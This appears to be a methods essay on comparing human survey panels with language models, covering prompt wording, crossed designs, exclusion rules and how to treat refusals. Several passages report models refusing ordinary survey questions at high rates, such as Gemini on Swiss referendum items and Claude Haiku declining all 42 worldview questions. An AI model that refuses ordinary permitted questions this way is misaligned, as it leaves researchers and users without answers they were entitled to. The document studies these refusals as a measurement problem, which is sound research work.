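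Sometimes people need the extra help, such as the short introduction to AmbiBench that Tamkin and colleagues gave to people but not to models. Some information is redundant for only one group. An American panel doesn't need to be told to answer as Americans, but a model without that instruction might answer for no country in particular. Adding "answer as an American adult" for the model alone makes sense if the researcher wants to know whether it can predict American opinion, but it spoils the comparison if the researcher wants the model's own judgement.

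Examples are another common difference. Schröder and colleagues gave both groups the same introduction, including a warning that strange words in the scenarios "are not errors", but only the models also saw scenarios with ratings filled in. These show a model how to use the scale, but they may also lead it to give similar ratings to similar sentences. They probably do not fully explain the result, because Dillion and colleagues' published prompts contain no examples, and their models also did worse on the reworded scenarios.

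Webson and colleagues discuss an argument by Andrew Lampinen, a researcher at DeepMind, that a test without examples can be unfair to models. People in experiments usually get some practice, while a model given no examples may continue the text instead of answering the question. This was a bigger problem for earlier models than for chatbots, which developers train to answer. However, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2026), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, studied tests of sexism, racism and morality and concluded that researchers can't apply human tests to models without adapting them.

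A reasonable rule is to keep the question identical and let the surrounding instructions differ only where one group would otherwise lack information that the other has. The researcher should publish both complete texts, including everything people saw on the screen. If it is unclear whether a difference is justified, the researcher can run the model with and without the extra text.

### Crossing the wordings with the groups

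If people see one wording and the model sees another, nobody can tell whether a difference in their answers comes from the respondents or the wording. A crossed design avoids this by giving every wording to both groups. It needs several questions, so that each person can see all the wordings without seeing any question twice.

Suppose 15 people and one model answer 12 questions about secrets, each written in three ways:

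1. The researcher writes wordings that are meant to have the same meaning, such as "Do you keep the secret?", "Do you tell anyone?" and "Do you stay silent?" The second reverses the meaning of yes and no.
2. A few people outside the panel check that the wordings are clear and mean the same thing.
3. The researcher divides the panel into three groups of five. Each group sees four questions in each wording, and the groups rotate so that five people answer every question in every wording.
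4. The model answers all 36 combinations of question and wording 20 times, always in a new conversation.

The second step matters because a writer can easily overlook a change of meaning. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) uses ten scenarios, each in two supposedly equivalent forms. The experimenter wrote all of them, and the paper leaves scenarios with human labels to later work. Experimenters can also vary a question by adding something that should make no difference. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) puts an unrelated sentence before a moral scenario and joins the two with the word "Later". Human participants should get the same additions, because an unrelated sentence might influence them too.

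These invented results show the share of answers in favour of keeping the secret:

| Wording | People (60 answers each) | Model (240 runs each) | Model minus people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do you keep the secret? | 70% | 95% | +25 |
| Do you tell anyone? | 65% | 60% | −5 |
| Do you stay silent? | 75% | 85% | +10 |
| Average | 70% | 80% | +10 |

A researcher who used only the first wording would report that the model keeps secrets far more often than people do, while one who used only the second would report that it does so slightly less often. The difference averages ten points, but it depends so heavily on the wording that the average alone would be misleading.

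From the first wording to the second, the share of answers in favor of keeping the secret falls by five points for people and by 35 for the model, which is 30 points more. A tendency to say yes would produce this pattern, because yes means keeping the secret in the first wording and telling someone in the second. If the tendency is equally strong in both, the model's share without it would be 77.5 percent, halfway between 95 and 60, and the tendency moves each result by 17.5 points.

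The human figures are much less certain than they look in the table. Even if all 60 answers to each wording were independent, the margin of error on people's five-point change would be about 17 points. The answers come from only 15 people and 12 questions, so the researcher should calculate confidence intervals by resampling people and questions rather than single answers.

The same layout works when a rewording deliberately changes the meaning, as in the scenarios about prisoners and marathon runners. Both groups should then change their answers, and the researcher tests whether the two changes are the same size.

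A report should show the result for every wording, along with the average, the range and the intervals. When there are dozens of combinations of wording, model and temperature, Cummins recommends a specification curve, a chart that orders the results from lowest to highest and marks the choices behind each one. The researcher should fix the list of combinations before seeing the answers, ideally in a preregistration. Otherwise, the researcher could leave out combinations with inconvenient results.

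With one question and ten people, a full crossed design isn't practical, because each wording would get only three or four people. The researcher can instead give all ten people one wording and the model several. If the model answers yes to every wording, its answer probably doesn't depend on the phrasing. If its answer changes with the wording, the researcher should report that and add that the effect of wording on people is unknown.

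## Records of excluded and unusable answers

In the secret-keeping example, the researcher excluded two of the twelve people, so the figure of 70 percent describes only the other ten. If both excluded people would have said no, the yes share of all twelve would be 7/12, or 58 percent. If both would have said yes, it would be 9/12, or 75 percent. In general, if y of N people say yes and m have no usable answer, the yes share lies between

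y/N and (y + m)/N

The width of this range is m/N, the share of people without a usable answer. The range holds regardless of why the answers are missing, but it describes only these twelve people. Applying Wilson's formula to both ends gives a range of about 32 to 91 percent for the population, compared with 40 to 89 percent for the ten people alone. With so few people, chance differences in who took part add more uncertainty than the two exclusions.

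Excluding people can change whether a difference is statistically significant. Comparing ten people with the model's 20 runs gave a p-value of 0.03. Including the two excluded people would give a p-value between 0.004 and 0.044, depending on their answers, so the difference would remain significant. If the researcher had excluded a third person and all three would have said yes, including them would give a p-value of 0.052, just above the 0.05 threshold.

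### How many people researchers remove

In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) tested whether people prefer words that chatbots overuse, such as "nuanced", by having 400 participants choose between pairs of research summaries. They removed 187 participants (46.8 percent). Eleven had completed fewer than ten of the 25 items. Another 158 failed a check made up of two items with instructions to click the left button. A further 18 answered too fast on at least five items.

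The paper reports excluding people who "failed to correctly answer both" check items, which could mean missing either one or missing both. Missing either is more likely, because even if all 389 remaining participants had clicked at random, only about 97 would have missed both, which is fewer than were excluded. Someone clicking at random would pass both items a quarter of the time. If everyone who failed was clicking at random, there were about 210 random clickers, and about 50 of them passed. The speed rule removed only 18 more people, so the researchers probably kept some participants who were not reading.

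The remaining participants gave 4,039 of a possible 8,000 ratings and chose the summary with more of the overused words 52.4 percent of the time. Depending on how the missing ratings would have gone, the figure for all 8,000 could be anywhere from 26 to 76 percent, a range too wide to be useful. It is more realistic to assume that the missing ratings would have been random, which gives 51.2 percent. This exclusion is easy to defend because removing random clickers makes a small preference easier to detect, and clicking the wrong button does not indicate which words someone likes.

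The speed rule would be less useful for a short question. Juzek and Ward set the minimum reading time at 225 milliseconds plus 25 milliseconds per character, and rejected ratings made in less than 40 percent of that time. The secret-keeping question has 75 characters, so the limit would be about 0.8 seconds, and hardly anyone would answer faster than that.

Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, excluded 37 of 227 people from a study of emotion in text. Some had finished suspiciously fast, and others had failed a screening test that required them to identify the main emotion in at least three of five passages. Such a test makes sense for a study of whether competent readers notice anger or fear. A similar test of values, in which people had to agree that certain acts were wrong, would remove people with unusual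 values before the study began.

*Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues, 2026) compared how people and 25 models interpret sentences such as "If Paul mows the lawn, he will get 50€". The study excluded 51 of its 364 human participants because they answered fewer than six of nine filler questions correctly, had a language disorder or identified as neurodivergent. The remaining 313 may interpret sentences more uniformly than the public does.

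Morosi and colleagues report no matching exclusion for models, although the models answered the same kind of filler questions. One model that stayed in the analysis got none of the critical questions right. The researchers sorted people's typed answers into true, false and undetermined, but the models' answers only into true and false, so there was no category for a model's reply that the sentence did not settle the matter.

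Other studies removed far fewer people. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler and colleagues, 2026) excluded four of 200 people because they could not recall a situation they had just read about. The information-card study excluded 14 of 212 students. *Interactions with large language models increase support for refugees* (Bashardoust, Bykanova and colleagues, 2026) used the same exclusion criteria across two British studies and one Kenyan study.

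| Study | People at the start | Removed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juzek and Ward | 400 | 187 | 46.8% |
| Diallo and colleagues | 227 | 37 | 16.3% |
| Morosi and colleagues | 364 | 51 | 14.0% |
| Bashardoust and colleagues, Kenya | 271 | 21 | 7.7% |
| Bashardoust and colleagues, Britain, first study | 583 | 29 | 5.0% |
| Isley and colleagues | 200 | 4 | 2.0% |
| Bashardoust and colleagues, Britain, long-term study | 562 | 8 | 1.4% |

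The same rule can affect populations differently. Nine people in Kenya and none in Britain failed the attention check used by Bashardoust and colleagues. The British participants had to speak English as their first language and have taken part in at least 50 earlier studies, while the Kenyans only had to be fluent in English. The check may therefore have partly measured familiarity with English or with online surveys.

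Some exclusions happen before the researcher sees the data. The research group Epoch AI (2026) surveyed 2,015 American adults with the polling firm Ipsos and included a fictitious AI service among the answers to catch careless respondents. The documentation first stated that nobody had chosen it. Epoch AI later corrected this, because Ipsos removes anyone who chooses the fictitious service before it delivers the data. The count of zero therefore did not show that everyone had paid attention. The correction did not change any published figures.

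### Answers that people write with AI

A person can pass every check and still submit an answer that a chatbot wrote, in which case the researcher is partly comparing model answers with model answers. This can make people and the model look more alike than they are. For example, if 70 percent of people would keep the secret and the model's answer is always yes, the gap is 30 points. If one person in five copies the model's answer, the human figure rises to 76 percent and the gap falls to 24 points.

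In the survey behind *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, 34 percent of online participants reported using language models to help answer open-ended questions. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, about 800 people from Prolific took part, and fewer than 10 percent used models very often. The 34 percent includes anyone who ever uses AI this way, so the share of answers written with it could be much lower. Both figures also depend on participants reporting their AI use honestly, though the researchers promised that admitting it would not affect access to future studies.

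In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) looked for signs of AI use in 250 responses from several surveys. The share of answers written with AI ranged from under 10 percent on Prolific to over 80 percent on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Even if the true share is 10 percent, a panel of ten has a 65 percent chance of including at least one such answer.

Measures such as asking people not to use AI or disabling copy and paste reduced AI use but did not necessarily improve the data. Xu and Malkin recommend recording keystrokes, since typing a paragraph usually produces a different record from pasting one, and adding questions and instructions designed to catch AI.

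Judging authorship by style is riskier. *An Investigation on How AI-Generated Responses Affect Software Engineering Surveys* (2025) identified 49 suspicious answers by their repetitive structure, uniform phrasing and superficial personal details, with help from an automatic detector. Nobody can calculate how many of these suspicions were wrong without knowing who wrote the answers. In a comparison of people with models, this kind of exclusion is also circular, because removing the human answers that sound most like a model makes the two groups look more different than they are.

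The most common reason people gave for using AI was needing help expressing their thoughts. A person might decide to keep the secret and ask a chatbot only to phrase the explanation. The researcher could then count the verdict but exclude the explanation from any analysis of wording. When it is unclear how much the chatbot contributed, the researcher can report the result with and without the answer.

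### What models return instead of an answer

*How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) sorted the responses of eight models into categories before scoring them. The examples here are invented replies to the secret-keeping question:

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Valid | "Yes" |
| Deflection | "Friendship is built on trust." |
| Hedge | "There are good arguments on both sides." |
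| Refusal | "I can't take a position on this." |
| Malformed | "7/10", when the prompt asks for yes or no |
| Truncated | "The main question is whether your friend" |
| Error | No reply, because the connection failed |

The study asked eight models how they value different outcomes. Five of them gave valid answers more than 97 percent of the time. Claude gave valid answers 63.3 percent of the time and refused 18.4 percent of the time. Hermes gave valid answers to 37.1 percent of the questions and malformed answers to 54.3 percent. A researcher who kept only valid answers would have data on nearly every question for five models, but on little more than a third of the questions for Hermes.

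The rates also depended on the questionnaire. On one that asked models directly for an exchange rate between outcomes, 71.9 percent of answers were valid and 8.6 percent were refusals. On one with qualitative choices, 92.3 percent of answers were valid. A model's refusal rate on one questionnaire is therefore weak evidence of how often it will refuse another.

Automatic labeling can also misclassify a considered answer as a refusal. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) flagged 4.3 percent of its trials as refusals, mostly on two veterinary questions. But in 118 of the 121 flagged replies from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the model had discussed the moral question and only declined to put its answer on a numerical scale. Of these replies, 81 were about assisted suicide, and a researcher who deleted them unread would lose what the model wrote on that subject.

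Even careful readers may not know what a truncated answer means. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) studied whether models abandon an answer when a user objects. Four people labelled 48 replies as correct, incorrect or erroneous. A length limit had cut off ten of the replies. Average agreement between pairs of labellers (kappa) was 0.63 on the complete replies but only 0.14 on the truncated ones. Ten replies are too few for a precise estimate, but agreement this low supports excluding truncated answers.

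When an answer is cut off at the length limit, it is better to run the model again with a higher limit than to exclude the answer. A model may write more when a question is difficult, so excluding truncated answers can remove the hardest questions.

### When the reason for exclusion is linked to the answer

If a power cut removes two people at random from a panel of twelve, the remaining ten are a smaller sample but not a biased one. But if people leave because they find the question upsetting, and those people usually say no, the share of yes answers among those who remain is too high.

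The same thing happens with questions. Suppose a questionnaire has 50 easy questions and 50 divisive ones, and a model agrees with the human majority on 95 percent of the easy questions and 60 percent of the divisive ones. Overall, it agrees 77.5 percent of the time. If it refuses 40 of the divisive questions at random, its agreement on the rest is about 89 percent, even though its remaining answers are the same. Gemini's refusals may have had a similar effect in dynomight's puzzles.

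Refusals often cluster by subject. In *Cross-Cultural Value Attribution in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), which tested models that process images as well as text, InternVL3-8B refused 65.1 percent of questions about political values, but only 0.8 percent about moral values and 0.1 percent about ethical values. Its overall refusal rate of 22 percent does not show this difference. Qwen2.5-VL refused none of the questions, so an analysis that kept only answered questions would compare the two models on different sets of questions.

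People and models avoid some of the same subjects. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) used 47 questions from the European Social Survey. People most often skipped the questions about where they stood between left and right (14.9 percent) and how often women exaggerate claims of sexual harassment at work (13.2 percent). At least one model completely refused each of these questions, so the study excluded both from its main analysis. This kept the comparison between models fair, but removed two questions that are probably among the most divisive.

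Dropping whole models causes a similar problem. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) tested 72 models on a Swiss political questionnaire and kept 66. Four of the excluded models had refused more than 25 percent of the questions, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused 83.6 percent. The results therefore describe models that answered most of the questions.

Whether a model crosses such a limit can depend on the prompt. On a separate set of questions about Swiss referendums, Gemini refused 98 percent of the time when the prompt was short and in German, but 13 percent of the time when the prompt included full context. A 25 percent limit would therefore exclude Gemini under the short German prompt but not under the one with full context.

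When a model plays many people in a study, refusals can change who is in the simulated sample. *Behavioral Coherence* (2025) had Llama-3.1-8B answer a survey about abortion as 627 personas, or descriptions of people to imitate. The model refused for 8 to 10 percent of personas in each of three rounds. Across all three, it refused at least once for 75.0 percent of personas whose race was "Other", compared with 8.1 percent of White personas. Dropping the refusals would leave a whiter sample than planned.

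*Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) found that refusals can also differ between the conditions of an experiment. If one version of a question makes a model refuse the hard cases, the remaining answers are no longer comparable with the answers to the other version.

A researcher can check whether unusable answers explain a result. In the study by Gupta and colleagues, one model reached the length limit in 21 percent of runs when an instruction was in one place and 38 percent when it was in another. Questions with a bigger difference in truncation did not have a bigger difference in results, and adjusting for truncation changed the main estimate only from 6.1 to 6.3 percentage points. A high rate of unusable answers is a reason to look for bias, but does not prove that there is any.

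### Removing the person who disagrees

In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges*, Casu, Battiato and Cavallaro (2026) asked six people to compare 120 pairs of answers written by models. They removed one person because that person agreed with the other five less than those five agreed with each other (.49 against .56). If these figures are averages over pairs of people, the removal raised average agreement from about .54 to .56 and discarded a sixth of the human judgements.

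Low agreement can indicate carelessness when one answer is clearly better. But a difference of .07 isn't enough to tell a careless person from one with a different standard. In most disagreements among the remaining five, one person called a tie and another chose a side, so the sixth person may have called ties more or less often. For one analysis, the researchers also reported the result with all six people. The top-ranked model stayed first, but the order of the middle-ranked models changed.

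On a value-sensitive question, the same rule removes people who disagree with the majority. In the secret-keeping panel, each of the three people who said no matches two of the nine others, or 22 percent. Those nine match each other in 61 percent of pairs, so the rule excludes all three people who said no. Each person who said yes matches 67 percent of the others and stays. The seven remaining answers are the same as the model's, so they no longer show any difference between people and the model.

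A better check for carelessness is to ask the same person the same question twice, some time apart. A sincere dissenter will usually give the same unpopular answer again. The limit on inconsistent answers should be generous, because Abdel Haq and colleagues found that ordinary people are inconsistent too.

### Whether a refusal is an answer

Leaving out refusals gives the wrong result if the researcher wants to know what users are told. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to keep a secret and gets a refusal has still received a response, which may affect what they do next. Refusals can also reveal something about the model. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected the role of a tax accountant who helps clients evade taxes, but answered all 18 questions in each of three other roles. The researchers reported the refusal because it was a response to that role.

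Human surveys often keep such responses too. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026) has a "No answer" category for people who skip a question on the web, or who refuse or say they don't know on the phone. Its percentages are calculated with these people included in the total.

A refusal may have little to do with the question, which is the main argument against counting it as an answer. A company can place a filter between the user and the model, and the filter may react to a single word. Gemini refused far fewer of the Swiss questions when the prompt included more context, which suggests that many of its refusals did not reflect a settled position on the issue. In the worldview study, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined all 42 questions with a 60-turn dialogue still in its context, giving as its reason that it lacked the grounds to defend positions on such contested questions.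 That reason concerns whether to answer and does not show which position the model would choose if it did.

Both arguments support giving refusals their own category rather than counting them as "no" or as the middle of a scale. Someone who refuses to say whether they would keep a secret has not decided to reveal it, and someone who refuses to give a rating has not chosen 3 out of 5.

Suppose the model had said yes in 12 of its 20 runs and refused in the other eight. It would have said yes in 100 percent of its answers but 60 percent of its runs, so a user would get a yes 60 percent of the time. If the model were forced to choose in every run, its yes share could be anywhere from 60 to 100 percent. This overlaps with the range of 58 to 75 percent for the twelve people, so the researcher can't tell which group would say yes more often if forced to choose.

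The comparison is fair only if people can also decline to answer. If the website requires them to choose before continuing, they can't refuse, even though a model may do so 40 percent of the time.

### A rule that can be checked

A researcher can avoid most of these problems by taking the following steps:

1. Before collecting any answers, write down every reason for exclusion and its exact limit. The best place is a preregistration, a dated public record of the planned design and analysis. If there are two check items, the rule should state whether people must pass one or both.
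2. Choose checks that are unrelated to the respondent's values. The recall question used by Isley and colleagues is a good example, since someone can remember a situation whatever they think of it.
3. Have someone apply the rule without knowing who gave the answer or, where possible, what the verdict was. A program can check times and word counts. For written answers, two people can decide separately and keep the answer if they disagree.
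4. Apply equivalent rules to people and models.
5. Report how many answers each reason removed from each group. Some respondents fail several checks, so the order of the checks should also be fixed in advance.
6. Report the main result with and without the exclusions. Where the excluded answers are unknown, report the bounds.

The rules for people and models can't always be identical, but many problems have a close equivalent:

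| Problem | Person | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Gives no verdict | Skips or declines the question | Refuses |
| Misunderstands the scenario | Fails a recall question | Fails the same question |
| Breaks the format | Writes "maybe" instead of yes or no | Does the same |
| Stops early | Closes the page halfway | Reaches the length limit |
| Does not write the answer | Pastes text from a chatbot | A separate filter returns a stock message |

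If the researcher runs a model again after a malformed answer, the survey form should also ask people to correct theirs. Minimum completion times have no useful equivalent for models, and they may need to differ between conditions. Bashardoust and colleagues excluded anyone who took less than a third of the median time for their own condition, because some conditions involved much longer conversations than others.

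An exclusion rule must also suit the question. The same study excluded people who wrote fewer than three words when asked to reflect on their conversation. That rule would remove everyone who answered the secret-keeping question with just "yes" or "no".

Suppose one of the two people excluded from the secret-keeping panel failed a recall question, and the other wrote "it depends how bad the secret is". Excluding the first person is reasonable. The second understood the question and noticed what it leaves out, so "it depends" should be its own category. There would then be eleven usable answers: seven yes, three no and one "it depends". With only one answer unknown, the yes share of all twelve people would be between 58 and 67 percent.
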